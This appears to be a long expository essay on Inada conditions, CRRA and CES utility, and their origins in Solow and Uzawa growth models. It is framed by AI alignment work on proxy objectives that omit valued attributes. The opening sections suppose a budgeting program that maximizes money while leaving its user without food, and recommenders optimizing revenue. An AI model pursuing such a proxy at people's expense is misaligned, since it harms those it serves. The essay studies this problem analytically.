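# Inada conditions and utility that falls without bound as an attribute nears zero

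## Utility, attributes and proxies: the background

In economics and decision theory, a utility function assigns a number to each state of the world, with higher numbers for states a person likes better. Economists use such functions to describe what people want, and engineers use similar ones to set goals for machines. The functions people write down usually leave things out. Some researchers in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue what people want, conclude from this that if a powerful enough system maximizes an objective that omits even one thing a person values, the person's loss can exceed any limit.

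Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) gave this claim a mathematical form in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. The paper opens with King Midas, who wishes that everything he touches turn to gold and starves once his food turns too. Midas also dies of hunger in Aristotle's *Politics*, but in Ovid's *Metamorphoses* the god Bacchus, who granted the wish, cancels it when Midas repents. In the paper's basic model, nobody interrupts the maximizer.

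*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that a capable enough agent causes catastrophe by maximizing a proxy for the true goal, unless the proxy takes an astronomical number of bits to describe. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) studies catastrophic proxies when the achievable states, and therefore human value, are bounded.

### A household with three attributes

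In CORE Econ's *Unit 3 Doing the best you can*, a chapter of an online economics textbook, a new graduate named Karim moves to Madrid, where he can earn €30 an hour. He can work at most 16 hours a day on average, because he has to sleep, eat and travel to work. Karim cares about free time and spending. Splitting his spending into food and everything else gives him three things to care about: food, leisure, and money for everything else.

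Each of these is an attribute, a measurable aspect of the world that matters to the person whose utility is at issue. Each day, Karim spends f euros on food, has ℓ hours of leisure (all the time he does not work, including sleep) and has m euros left for everything else. A state of his world is a list (f, ℓ, m), and his utility function U assigns each state a number. More of any attribute raises U if the other two stay the same. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell make the same assumption for any number of attributes.

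Karim does not need to know his own utility function. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth stresses that the true function can be as complicated as we like, and can include concerns for fairness and justice, because nobody has to write it down or calculate with it. It represents whatever makes one state better than another.

Marginal utility is the gain in utility from a small increase in one attribute, per unit of increase. Suppose, with invented numbers, that food gives Karim 0 units of utility if he spends nothing on it, 6 units at €10 a day, 9 at €20 and 10 at €30. Each of the first ten euros then adds 0.6 on average, each of the next ten adds 0.3, and each of the last ten adds 0.1. A utility function with this shape is concave: its graph rises but bends towards the horizontal. In symbols, u is concave if, for any two amounts x and y and any weight w between 0 and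 1,

u(wx + (1 − w)y) ≥ w·u(x) + (1 − w)·u(y).

Karim's numbers fit because he gets 6 units at €10, which is more than 4.5, the average of what he gets at €0 and €20.

Concavity implies that Karim's marginal utility never rises as he eats more, but it doesn't determine how large marginal utility becomes as the amount he eats falls to zero. Growth theorists often assume that it grows without limit, which is called an Inada condition.

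Karim cannot have as much of everything as he would like. His food and his other spending have to come out of his wages, so f + m can be at most 30 × (24 − ℓ). Moving everything to one side gives his resource constraint:

f + m + 30ℓ − 720 ≤ 0.

Each hour of leisure means €30 he doesn't earn. If he takes 14 hours of leisure, he works 10, earns €300, and divides that between food and the rest. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell write their constraint in the same form, C(s) ≤ 0, where s is the state and C rises with every attribute. Once the resources run out, increasing one attribute requires reducing another.

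The world also limits each attribute from below. The lowest value an attribute can take in the world is its physical floor, written b. Karim can work at most 16 hours a day, so his floor on free time is 8 hours, and his floor on spending is zero. A subsistence level, by contrast, belongs to the utility function. CORE Econ gives Karim the function (t − 6)²(c − 45), where t is free time in hours and c is total spending in euros, and he gets no utility unless t is above 6 and c is above 45. A day of maximum work therefore leaves him above his subsistence level of free time, but a day without wages puts him below his subsistence level of spending.

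Suppose Karim lets a budgeting program make his decisions and instructs it to make m as large as possible. The quantity m is a proxy, the objective actually maximized in place of true utility. Food and leisure are omitted attributes, which true utility depends on but the proxy leaves out. The plan that maximizes m is to work 16 hours a day, spend nothing on food and keep €480 a day. Aristotle saw the same confusion in real households. He argued that managing a household has a limit, because its purpose is to live well, while money-making has none, and that people who mistake one for the other accumulate money without end.

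Nobody who thought about it would give Karim's program that instruction, because food is an obvious attribute to include. In practice, people omit attributes mostly because they cannot measure them. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe a designer of an online content recommender who cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and the well-being of the community. Revenue is easy to measure and community well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designer optimizes for revenue and engagement quality. Neth finds the same habit outside computing, in schools that care about education but measure test scores and in governments that care about welfare but measure GDP.

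A proxy can also be wrong when it includes every attribute people care about. In Neth's example, the true utility weights two attributes unequally, but the proxy adds them up without weights because nobody knows what the weights are. Similarly, in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, people value 2a + b and the system maximizes a + 2b. A proxy may even track something people do not care about, in the hope that it correlates with something they do. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's claim about unlimited loss concerns proxies that omit an attribute, and Karim's program is one of these.

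### Ranking states and measuring the distance between them

A ranking of plans is enough to say that Karim's plan is worse than a sensible one, but not how much worse. The claim that "the loss can exceed any limit" is about the size of the loss, so it requires more than a ranking.

An ordinal utility function only ranks states. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), a traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. The numbers 0, 1 and 2 for Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff represent that ranking, and so do 0, 1 and 1,000. Neither set shows whether Bangkok is nearly as good as Cardiff or barely better than Amsterdam.

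A second example in the same entry shows that averages of ordinal utilities are meaningless. Suppose one coin toss is between outcomes with ordinal utilities 2 and 4, and another is between outcomes with utilities 0 and 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5, which seems to favour the first toss. But the 5 only shows that its outcome is the best of the four, and 10 would show that just as well. With 10, the averages are 3 and 5, which favours the second toss, although the traveller's ranking of the outcomes has not changed.

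A cardinal utility function also gives meaning to ratios of utility differences. The usual way to obtain one, which Frank Ramsey proposed in 1926 and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed in 1944, is to vary the chances in a gamble until a person is indifferent between the gamble and a certain outcome. Suppose the traveller is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If the utility of a lottery is the average of the utilities of its prizes, weighted by their chances, then Bangkok's utility lies three quarters of the way from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's. With Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, Bangkok is at 3/4.

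The choice of 0 and 1 for the two ends was arbitrary. With Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5, Bangkok goes to 4, because 4 is three quarters of the way from 1 to 5. Call the old scale u and the new one v, and v = 4u + 1 for all three cities. A relation of this kind holds between any two scales that represent the same choices among gambles. Let p be the chance of Cardiff at which the traveller is indifferent between the lottery and some city X that ranks between the two ends. Then

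u(X) = u(Amsterdam) + p·[u(Cardiff) − u(Amsterdam)],

and the same equation holds with v in place of u. The number p is a fact about the traveller and does not depend on the scale. Eliminating it leaves v = a·u + k, where a is a positive constant, the ratio of the two scales' gaps between Amsterdam and Cardiff, and k is another constant. For a city that ranks above Cardiff or below Amsterdam, a lottery with that city as a prize does the same job. So two things about a cardinal scale are a matter of free choice, its zero and its unit, and the traveller's preferences settle all the rest.

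Celsius and Fahrenheit are related in the same way. On either scale, one rise in temperature can be twice as large as another, but it makes no sense to call 20 degrees twice as hot as 10. A zero or negative level of utility likewise has no meaning by itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* point out that a meaningful zero would need a further assumption, such as some privileged option that every rational person must place at zero. Comparing one person's scale with another's also takes more assumptions. Two travellers could agree on the ranking and on the 3/4, yet one might be delighted to go to Cardiff while the other merely dislikes it less than the alternatives. Neth notes that this problem comes up whenever the attributes are the well-being of different people, since a single utility function over them assumes that the problem has already been solved.

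Whether marginal utility diminishes depends on the cardinal scale. CORE Econ warns that the actual values of Karim's utility function, (t − 6)²(c − 45), where t is hours of free time and c is spending, often mean nothing, and that multiplying it by 23 would leave his preferences unchanged. Taking its cube root also preserves his ranking, but it can change whether marginal utility rises or falls. With spending held at €145, going from 8 to 9 hours of free time adds 500 units on the original function and going from 9 to 10 adds 700, so marginal utility rises. On the cube root, the same two steps add about 2.3 and then 2.0, so marginal utility falls. Karim would make the same trades between time and money under both functions. With 15 hours free and €540 to spend, he would give up €94 for one more hour, and with 19 hours and €282 he would give up only €32.

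The two functions imply different choices about a gamble. Suppose Karim can have either 9 free hours for certain or a coin toss between 8 and 10. Under the original function, the toss has an average utility of 1,000 and the certain option has 900, so he should take the toss. Under the cube root, the averages are about 9.5 and 9.7, so he should refuse it. Anyone who claims that his marginal utility of leisure falls, or falls at a particular speed, is therefore either making a claim about the risks he would accept or relying on some other way of measuring strength of preference.

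### Four separate questions

The claim that omitting one attribute from a proxy can cause an unbounded loss raises four separate questions. The first is what the assumptions about utility near zero mean, and in particular whether an infinitely valuable first unit of a good is the same as an infinite loss when the good runs out. The second is why economists made these assumptions, since an assumption that keeps a model of economic growth well behaved may have no evidence behind it about people close to starving. The third is what the assumptions imply when somebody maximizes a proxy, which depends on how low each attribute can physically fall as well as on the shape of the utility function. The fourth is whether the assumptions are believable. The claim of unbounded loss has to hold when the utility scale changes, and a person whose utility fell to minus infinity would have to treat any risk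 of reaching that point, however small, as infinitely bad.

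## Infinite marginal utility and infinite loss are different properties

Suppose Karim's marginal utility of food rises without limit as the amount he eats falls to zero, as the Inada condition requires. He may still lose only a finite amount of utility when the food runs out, because marginal utility is a rate, and a rate can rise without limit over a very short stretch and still add up to a small total.

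### The conditions in full

Economists state the conditions for two kinds of function. One is a production function, which gives the output that an economy gets from its inputs. Let F(K, L) be the output from K units of capital, such as machines and buildings, and L units of labour. The marginal product of an input is the extra output per unit of extra input. Growth theorists usually assume that both marginal products are positive, that each falls as its input grows, and that doubling both inputs doubles output, a property known as constant returns to scale. The Inada conditions, which the economist Ken-Ichi Inada set out in 1963, add four limits. Irmen and Maußner (2017), in *A Note on the Characterization of the Neoclassical Production Function*, write them as follows:

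- The marginal product of capital goes to infinity as K goes to 0.
- The marginal product of capital goes to 0 as K goes to infinity.
- The marginal product of labour goes to infinity as L goes to 0.
- The marginal product of labour goes to 0 as L goes to infinity.

With constant returns to scale, output per worker depends only on capital per worker, k = K/L, so it can be written as a function of one variable, f(k). Chilarescu (2026), in *Some properties of a production function*, lists these conditions: f(0) = 0; f(k) grows without limit; the slope f′(k) is always positive and always falling; and the slope goes to infinity as k nears 0 and to 0 as k grows. Greiner's encyclopedia entry *Inada Conditions* omits the requirement that f(k) grow without limit. According to lecture notes from the University of Copenhagen (2012), authors who assume "the Inada conditions" do not always make clear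 which of the four limits they mean.

The other kind is a utility function. Acemoglu (2009), in *Economic Growth Lectures 5 and 6*, assumes that the utility of consumption, u(c), is increasing and concave, and then imposes two limits:

u′(c) → ∞ as c → 0, and u′(c) → 0 as c → ∞,

where u′(c) is marginal utility. The limit at infinity concerns a person who has so much that a little more hardly matters. A person who is running out of something is at the other end, so for omitted attributes the limit at zero is the one that counts.

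An infinite marginal product at zero capital cannot produce an infinite loss of output. For example, the marginal product of f(k) = √k is infinite at zero, but an economy that loses all its capital loses only the output it had, because f(0) = 0. Acemoglu's two limits on utility come with no equivalent condition, so they do not determine the level of utility at zero.

### From the slope to the level

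Start Karim at some amount of food c₀ and take the food away a little at a time. Each small step costs him his marginal utility at that point times the size of the step. Adding up the steps gives

u(0) = u(c₀) − ∫ u′(c) dc,

with the integral running from 0 to c₀. The integral is the area under the graph of marginal utility. Utility at zero is minus infinity only if this area is infinite, and a graph that shoots up near zero can still have a finite area under it if the spike is thin enough.

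The utility function u(c) = 2√c has infinite marginal utility at zero, but falling to zero causes only a finite loss. Marginal utility is 1/√c, so if Karim spends €25 a day on food, an extra euro is worth about 0.2 units to him. His marginal utility is 1 unit per euro when he spends €1, 10 when he spends a cent, and 100 when he spends a hundredth of a cent, and it rises without limit as his spending nears zero. But his total utility at €25 is 10 units, so he loses only 10 units if he spends nothing. The first euro is worth 2 units and the first cent is worth 0.2. Every finite amount of food has finite value to him, so the common explanation of the Inada condition, that the first unit of a good is infinitely valuable, is false for this function.

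The table compares the square root with two other utility functions, the logarithm and −1/c. All three have the same marginal utility at one euro.

| Food per day | 2√c: slope | 2√c: level | ln c: slope | ln c: level | −1/c: slope | −1/c: level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| €1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 1 cent | 10 | 0.2 | 100 | −4.6 | 10,000 | −100 |
| 0.01 cent | 100 | 0.02 | 10,000 | −9.2 | 100,000,000 | −10,000 |
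| limit at zero | ∞ | 0 | ∞ | −∞ | ∞ | −∞ |

These functions belong to one family, constant relative risk aversion (CRRA) utility:

u(c) = c^(1−γ)/(1−γ) if γ is positive and not 1, and u(c) = ln c if γ = 1.

The curvature of utility is γ. When c rises by 1%, marginal utility falls by about γ%. The square root has γ = 1/2, the logarithm has γ = 1, and −1/c has γ = 2. Marginal utility is c^(−γ), which goes to infinity as c nears zero for every positive γ, as the University of Oslo's *CRRA-utility* (2013) points out. The Inada condition at zero is therefore very easy to meet. It holds even with γ = 0.01, where the graph of utility is almost a straight line and marginal utility is only about 5% higher at one cent than at one euro.

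Whether CRRA utility has a finite limit at zero depends on γ. Suppose Karim starts with one euro's worth of food and it is halved repeatedly. Each halving lowers his utility by 2^(γ−1) times as much as the one before. With γ = 1/2, the losses are 0.59, 0.41, 0.29 and so on, and they add up to 2. With γ = 1, every loss is 0.69, so the total grows without limit. With γ = 2, the losses are 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. The total loss is finite if γ is below 1 and infinite if γ is 1 or more. Every CRRA function with positive γ meets the Inada condition at zero, but only those with γ ≥ 1 fall without bound as food nears zero.

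Wakker (2008), in *Explaining the Characteristics of the Power (CRRA) Utility Family*, shows that the logarithm is the only natural choice at γ = 1, though the switch can look arbitrary. He rescales every function in the family to equal 0 at c = 1 and 1 at c = 2. The curves for γ = 0.9 and γ = 1.1 are then almost indistinguishable from the logarithm over the range he plots. At zero, however, the curve for γ = 0.9 falls only to about −14 and the curve for γ = 0.99 to about −144, while every curve with γ ≥ 1 falls without bound. A difference in curvature too small to see at ordinary levels of consumption can therefore determine whether the loss at zero is finite or infinite.

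Suen (2009), in *Bounding the CRRA Utility Functions*, lets relative risk aversion γ vary with c, assuming only that it is continuous, bounded and never negative. If γ is above zero at c = 0, the Inada condition holds there. If γ is at least 1 everywhere between zero and some amount x, utility is unbounded below. If γ is below 1 throughout that range, including at zero, utility at zero is finite. The proof bounds marginal utility for c below x. When γ is at least 1, marginal utility is at least u′(x)·x/c, and the area under that curve from 0 to x is infinite. When γ never exceeds some number g below 1, marginal utility is at most u′(x)·(x/c)^g, and the area under that curve is u′(x)·x/(1 − g), which is finite.

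If γ rises to 1 as c falls to zero, the loss can be infinite or finite. The marginal utilities 1/(c·ln(1/c)) and 1/(c·ln(1/c)²) both have such a γ, but the first gives an infinite loss and the second a finite one, because the extra logarithm makes the area under the marginal utility curve converge.

Suen modified CRRA utility because the standard mathematical tools for planning over time assume a bounded function. He keeps the CRRA function above some threshold, which can be as small as one likes. Below it, he lets γ fall linearly to a value between 0 and 1 as consumption falls to zero. For example, suppose utility is logarithmic above one cent a day, and γ falls from 1 at one cent to 1/2 at zero. Marginal utility still goes to infinity, but utility at zero is now about −7.4, the value of ln c at six hundredths of a cent. Someone with this utility function makes exactly the same choices as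 someone with plain logarithmic utility as long as neither ever faces less than a cent a day, even though only the person with plain logarithmic utility can lose infinitely much.

### An infinite loss requires an infinite slope

The implication does hold in the other direction, provided u is concave. The graph of a concave function lies on or below each of its tangent lines. Draw the tangent at a small amount c and follow it up to c₀:

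u(c₀) ≤ u(c) + u′(c)·(c₀ − c), and therefore u′(c) ≥ [u(c₀) − u(c)]/(c₀ − c).

If u is concave, then u′(c) ≥ [u(c₀) − u(c)]/(c₀ − c) for any c below a fixed c₀. If u(c) falls to minus infinity as c goes to zero, the numerator grows without limit while the denominator approaches c₀, so marginal utility goes to infinity. Without concavity, this conclusion can fail. A utility function shaped like a staircase that descends without bound as c nears zero, with flat landings between the steps, has marginal utility that keeps returning to zero.

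Among concave functions, assuming that utility falls without bound near zero is stronger than assuming the Inada condition. Logarithmic utility falls without bound and therefore satisfies the Inada condition, but the Inada condition alone does not imply an infinite loss.

An attribute's singular point is the value at which utility falls to minus infinity. For ln c this is zero, unless the scale of c is shifted. Wakker points out that under CRRA utility, changing the unit of c from euros to cents does not affect any choice, but moving its zero does. Researchers who measure happiness often use ln(c + t) with a positive t. At c = 0 this function has the finite level ln t and the finite slope 1/t, so it has neither property. Others subtract a quantity s, such as the consumption a person needs to survive. The function ln(c − s) has its singular point at s, which a person can reach while consumption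 is still positive.

### Several attributes

Karim cares about more than food. The most common utility function for two attributes x and y is the Cobb–Douglas function, x^a·y^b, with a and b positive. Its logarithm is a·ln x + b·ln y. Because the logarithm is an increasing function, both functions give the same ranking of states in which Karim has some of each attribute.

The functions differ at the boundary, where an attribute is missing. Suppose a = b = 1/2 and y stays at 1. As x falls from 1 to 0.01 and then to 0.0001, the Cobb–Douglas function goes from 1 to 0.1 to 0.01, and it reaches 0 when x does, so the most Karim can lose is 1. The sum of logarithms goes from 0 to −2.3 to −4.6 and falls without bound as x approaches 0. Karim's ranking of states does not determine whether his loss is finite or infinite.

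Both functions rank a state with no x, however much y it has, below any state with some of each. An attribute is essential if no amount of the others can make up for its absence. Essentiality depends only on the ranking, so a change of scale cannot create or remove it, whereas infinite slope and infinite loss depend on the scale.

CORE Econ's textbook gives Karim the utility function (t − 6)²(c − 45), where t is hours of free time and c is spending in euros. Both are essential when measured from their subsistence levels of 6 hours and €45. But the marginal utility of spending at €45 is (t − 6)², which is 100 on a day with 16 free hours. The marginal utility of free time at 6 hours is zero. The logarithm of this function, 2·ln(t − 6) + ln(c − 45), has an infinite slope and an infinite loss at both subsistence levels.

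Karim's trades are the same on both scales. Close to subsistence, he will give up 2(c − 45)/(t − 6) euros for each extra hour of free time, at the margin, and this rate rises without limit as t nears 6. An economist can therefore make an Inada condition depend only on preferences by stating it in terms of exchange rates between attributes. Even that version does not guarantee that an attribute is essential.

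### Slope without essentiality, and essentiality without slope

To pull these properties apart, economists use functions with a constant elasticity of substitution (CES). The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how readily people replace one thing with another. If the relative price of two goods changes by 1%, the ratio in which people consume them changes by σ%. With equal weights on x and y, the CES function is

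U = [½·x^r + ½·y^r]^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ,

and at σ = 1 it becomes the Cobb–Douglas function. Irmen and Maußner work out its limits for production, and the same algebra applies to utility.

When σ = 2, r = 1/2 and U = (√x + √y)²/4. The marginal utility of x is (1 + √(y/x))/4, which goes to infinity as x nears zero. But with no x at all, U is y/4, not zero, so x is not essential. The state with one unit of each attribute has U = 1, and so does the state with no x and four units of y. Someone with these preferences would give up y at an unlimited rate for the first bit of x, yet three more units of y would fully make up for losing their only unit of x.

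When σ = 1/2, r = −1 and U = 2xy/(x + y). If x = 0, U is 0 for every y, so x is essential. But the marginal utility of x is 2y²/(x + y)², which is finite at x = 0, where it equals 2. Irmen and Maußner find that for every σ except 1, the inputs are either essential or have an infinite slope at zero, but not both. They are essential when σ is below 1 and have an infinite slope at zero when σ is above 1.

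A utility function that adds up a CRRA term for each attribute also has a constant elasticity of substitution, equal to 1/γ (derived in the University of Oslo note). With γ = 2, the sum is −1/x − 1/y and the elasticity is 1/2. This sum equals −2/U, where U is the function 2xy/(x + y) just described, so the two functions rank all states with positive x and y identically. At x = 0, U has a finite slope and a finite value, while the sum has an infinite slope and a value of minus infinity. "Essential but with a finite slope" and "essential with an infinite loss" can therefore describe the same person.

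For a sum of CRRA terms that share the same γ, essentiality and boundedness both change at γ = 1. If γ is 1 or more, losing any attribute completely causes an infinite loss of utility, and no finite quantity of the others can make up for it. If γ is below 1, the loss is finite, and enough of the other attributes will always make up for it because their terms grow without limit. Economists treat the slope of a production function as a fact but are more cautious about the slope of a utility function, because the unit of utility is arbitrary, whereas doubling a production function, as Wakker notes, makes a real difference.

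### What the conditions imply for production

With two inputs, the four Inada conditions together imply much more than the limit at zero does alone. Irmen and Maußner prove that, under constant returns to scale, the four conditions hold exactly when both inputs are essential and output grows without limit as either input does. Constant returns make output per unit of capital depend only on the proportions of the inputs, and cutting a factory's labour to a thousandth changes those proportions just as multiplying its capital by a thousand would. If the marginal product of capital falls to zero as capital grows, its average product does too, so the output of a fixed stock of capital falls to zero as its labour does. Labour is therefore essential because of the limit of capital's marginal product at infinity, not its limit at zero.

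This explains why, in the CES family, only the Cobb–Douglas case meets all four conditions. The inputs are not essential when σ is above 1, and output has a ceiling when σ is below 1. For example, with σ = 1/2 and one unit of capital, output cannot exceed 2 however much labour is added. Under the four conditions, enough workers could produce any amount of output with a single machine. Färe and Primont (2002), in *Inada Conditions and the Law of Diminishing Returns*, found the conditions fundamentally inconsistent with the law of diminishing returns as the production theorist Ronald Shephard formulated it.

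Cobb–Douglas is the only CES function that satisfies the Inada conditions. Barelli and Pessôa (2003), in *Inada conditions imply that production function must be asymptotically Cobb-Douglas*, argued that every production function satisfying them must resemble Cobb–Douglas at the extremes. They showed that any smooth, strictly concave production function can be sandwiched between two CES functions on an open interval. (Suen later used a similar sandwich for marginal utility near zero.) Litina and Palivos (2008), in *Do Inada conditions imply that production function must be asymptotically Cobb-Douglas?*, repaired a mistake in the proof and kept the main result, that the elasticity of substitution tends to 1, but denied that this amounts to the Cobb–Douglas form.

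One example is a function from *A note on 2-input neoclassical production functions* (Moysan and Senouci, 2016), which for large k is f(k) = k/(1 + ln k). It meets the Inada conditions at infinity, since it grows without limit while its slope falls to zero, and its elasticity of substitution tends to 1. If capital earns its marginal product, the owners of capital receive a share ln k/(1 + ln k) of output. That share is 0.9 when k is about 8,100 and keeps rising towards 1, whereas under a Cobb–Douglas function it would be a constant below 1.

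Moysan and Senouci also give an example in which the Inada conditions hold but the elasticity swings between 2/3 and 2 forever as k grows, so even the repaired result needs the extra premise that the elasticity has a limit. They prove that factor shares can fluctuate forever under the Inada conditions too. This contradicts De la Fonteijne (2015), *Do Inada Conditions imply Cobb-Douglas Asymptotic Behavior*, which defends the full Cobb–Douglas conclusion by arguing that capital's share must eventually move in one direction because k, f and f′ each do. A combination of quantities that each move in one direction can still fluctuate. Alcalá (2014), in *On the relation between regular variation and the asymptotic elasticity of substitution*, recovers the Cobb–Douglas form for the narrower class of regularly varying functions, which roughly means functions that behave like a power of k at the extremes.

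Chilarescu nonetheless takes it as proved that the conditions lead to the Cobb–Douglas form. His own production function does approach that form at both ends, though not necessarily with the same exponent. In one of his numerical cases, the exponent is 0.8 near zero and 0.98 for large k.

With more than two inputs, even the link between the Inada conditions and essentiality breaks. Irmen and Maußner give the example

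F = X₁^α·X₂^(1−α) + X₁^α·X₂^β·X₃^(1−α−β),

with α and β positive and adding up to less than 1. Think of X₁ as land, X₂ as labour and X₃ as fertiliser. The first term is what land and labour grow by themselves, and the second is what fertiliser adds. All six Inada conditions hold, including an infinite marginal product for the first pinch of fertiliser. But the farm still has a harvest without any. With α = 1/2, β = 1/4 and one unit of each input, output is 2. Without fertiliser it is 1, and four times as much land brings it back to 2.

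The two-input argument fails here because removing the fertiliser gives the same proportions as increasing land and labour together without limit, and the Inada conditions restrict only what happens when one input grows by itself. Irmen and Maußner trace the belief that it holds to Barro and Sala-i-Martin's textbook *Economic Growth*, whose proof works only for two inputs. Karim's utility function has three attributes (food, leisure and other spending), so even if it met the Inada conditions for all three, he might still make up for the loss of one with more of the others.

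## How the boundary conditions entered growth theory

Economists first used the limits on marginal products to prove that a growing economy settles into a steady state. The limits on marginal utility became standard a few years later, when some of them turned from describing how much societies save to asking how much they should save.

### Solow's steady state

In the early 1950s, the leading model of long-run growth, by Roy Harrod and Evsey Domar, assumed that capital and labour work only in fixed proportions. Suppose each unit of yearly output takes four units of capital, and people save 12% of output. Capital then grows at 3% a year. If the labour force grows at 4%, more and more workers have no machines, and if it grows at 2%, more and more machines stand idle. Avoiding both problems requires capital and labour to grow at the same rate, and nothing in the model makes them do so. Solow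 (1956), in *A Contribution to the Theory of Economic Growth*, traced this "knife-edge" to the fixed proportions and let firms substitute capital for labour.

In his model, people save a constant fraction s of output and add it to the capital stock. The labour force grows at rate n, and capital wears out at rate δ. (Solow counts output net of wear, so δ doesn't appear in his own equation.) If f(k) is output per worker when each worker has k units of capital, then

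change in k = s·f(k) − (n + δ)·k.

Investment per worker is s·f(k), and (n + δ)·k is the investment needed to replace worn-out machines and equip new workers. When the two are equal, k stays constant and the economy is in a steady state.

Under the Inada conditions there is exactly one steady state with positive capital, and the economy moves towards it from any positive starting point. To see why, divide the equation by k:

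growth rate of k = s·f(k)/k − (n + δ).

Only the average product of capital, f(k)/k, varies. Because f is strictly concave, its tangent at k meets the vertical axis above f(0), which cannot be negative. So f(k) is greater than k·f′(k), which means the average product exceeds the marginal product and therefore falls as k grows. As k approaches zero, the marginal product goes to infinity, so the average product does too. As k grows without bound, the marginal product goes to zero, and so does the average product. Since the average product falls continuously from infinity to zero, it equals (n + δ)/s at exactly one value of k. Capital k grows when it is below that value and shrinks when it is above.

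The table shows the steady-state capital per worker when n + δ is 10% a year, for three production functions. The square root meets both conditions on the slope. The slope of 2k/(1 + k) is only 2 at zero, and the slope of (½√k + 1)² never falls below ¼.

| Saving rate | √k | 2k/(1 + k) | (½√k + 1)² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0.16 | none: k shrinks to zero | 0.86 |
| 10% | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 20% | 4 | 3 | 23.3 |
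| 40% | 16 | 7 | none: k grows forever |

With the second function and a saving rate of 4%, an economy that starts with one unit of capital per worker loses 6% of it in the first year. The decline slows towards 2% a year but never stops, because even the first unit of capital, with its marginal product of 2, yields only 0.08 of new investment, and 0.10 is needed to keep capital per worker constant. The economy has a steady state with positive capital only if it saves more than 5%. Under the square root, an economy that saves 1% still has such a steady state, though with only a hundredth of a unit of capital per worker.

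Solow's paper includes both kinds of failure. He drew a curve of the same shape as 2k/(1 + k), with the slope at zero set exactly where the steady state disappears, and called the result "forever diminishing income per capita". The third function in the table comes from a family he worked through, in which an economy that saves enough accumulates capital per worker without limit. He also drew a production curve that is not concave and crosses the line (n + δ)·k three times, so that of two economies with the same technology and saving rate, the poor one stays poor and the rich one stays rich. For the Cobb–Douglas function, he gave essentially the argument above, that the marginal product rises indefinitely as k falls, so investment must start above the line and later cross it. Both limits hold for Cobb–Douglas, but Solow did not impose them on production in general.

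A particular economy can have a positive steady state under much weaker assumptions than the Inada conditions. For a concave f with f(0) = 0, one exists whenever s·f′(0) is greater than n + δ and s·f′(k) eventually falls below it. If people save 20% and n + δ is 10%, the slope only has to be above ½ at zero and below ½ at some larger k. By assuming that the slope is infinite at zero and approaches zero as k grows, a theorist covers every positive saving rate and every rate of population growth without checking the numbers.

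### Uzawa's two sectors and Inada's name

The limits became general assumptions when economists split Solow's single good into two. *On a Two-Sector Model of Economic Growth* (Uzawa 1961) and a sequel two years later studied an economy in which one sector makes consumption goods, another makes machines, and both use labour and machines. Hirofumi Uzawa was a mathematician who had come to economics through Marx. In *An Interview with Hirofumi Uzawa* (Okuno-Fujiwara and Shell 2008), he said the model came out of a summer he spent trying to put the second volume of *Das Kapital* into precise analytical form. So in the first version, capitalists save all their profits and workers spend all their wages. Uzawa recalled that this made stability difficult to prove, and that the Inada condition was related to the difficulty.

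The connection follows from the equations that HET Website's *The Uzawa Two-Sector Growth Model* lists. If capitalists save all profits and nobody else saves, spending on new machines equals profits. Each machine earns its marginal product, so profits equal the number of machines times the marginal product of a machine in the machine-making sector, valued at the price of machines. The price cancels from both sides, which leaves

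growth rate of capital = f_i′(k_i),

where k_i is capital per worker in the machine-making sector and f_i is that sector's output per worker. In a steady state, capital grows as fast as labour, so f_i′(k_i) must equal n. (The equations leave out wear.) A slope that falls from infinity to zero takes the value n exactly once, whatever n is. In Solow's model the average product had to cross a certain level, and here the marginal product itself has to.

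Workers and machines can move between the sectors, so wages divided by the earnings of a machine must be the same in both. Within a sector this ratio equals f/f′ − k, where k is capital per worker. Under the Inada conditions, the ratio rises from zero to infinity as k does. At zero capital, output is zero and f′ is infinite. For large k, the wage f − k·f′ keeps growing while f′ goes to zero. The consumption sector therefore has exactly one amount of capital per worker that matches any given ratio in the machine-making sector. This is why the theory imposes the limits on both production functions.

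The boundary limits ensure that a steady state exists, but not that the economy reaches it. Suppose that more capital per worker always raises wages relative to the earnings of machines. Firms in the machine-making sector then use more capital per worker, f_i′ falls, and the growth of capital slows, which pulls the economy back to the steady state. But in a two-sector economy, one stock of capital may be consistent with several wage levels, because a change in wages also changes who has income and therefore what people buy. Uzawa excluded this with a separate assumption that the consumption sector uses more capital per worker than the machine-making sector.

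Ken-Ichi Inada had known Uzawa since their student days and later took him to a study group on non-Marxian economics. Inada's 1963 paper, subtitled "Comments and a Generalization", appeared in the same journal and the same month as Uzawa's sequel. In *On the Stability of Growth Equilibria in Two-Sector Models*, Inada (1971, a reprint) praised Uzawa's stability proof and said he wanted to examine how its assumptions related to its results. This interest in assumptions is probably why the conditions carry Inada's name, since he made explicit what Uzawa had used. Kamihigashi (2003), in *Almost sure convergence to zero in stochastic growth models*, notes that Inada took the conditions from Uzawa and that neither gave an economic justification for them.

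### From production to utility

Solow and Uzawa took saving behaviour as given. Frank Ramsey had asked in 1928 how much a nation ought to save, and he refused to give the utility of later generations less weight than that of earlier ones. But total utility over an endless future is usually infinite, so totals cannot rank saving plans. Ramsey instead fixed a state of "bliss" and measured how far each plan falls short of it. If the yearly shortfalls are 1, ½, ¼ and so on, the total is 2, and the plan can be compared with others. If the shortfall stays at 1 forever, the total is infinite and the plan is ruled out.

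Koopmans (1965), in *On the Concept of Optimal Economic Growth*, describes bliss as an upper boundary, the point where either consumers want nothing more or extra capital produces nothing more, whichever comes first. For a growing population, Koopmans replaced bliss with the golden rule path, the steady state with the highest consumption per worker, where f′(k) = n + δ. If f(k) = √k and n + δ is 10%, each worker on this path has 25 units of capital, produces 5 and consumes 2.5. He proved that no feasible path can exceed the golden rule path's total utility by more than a fixed amount, however long the horizon.

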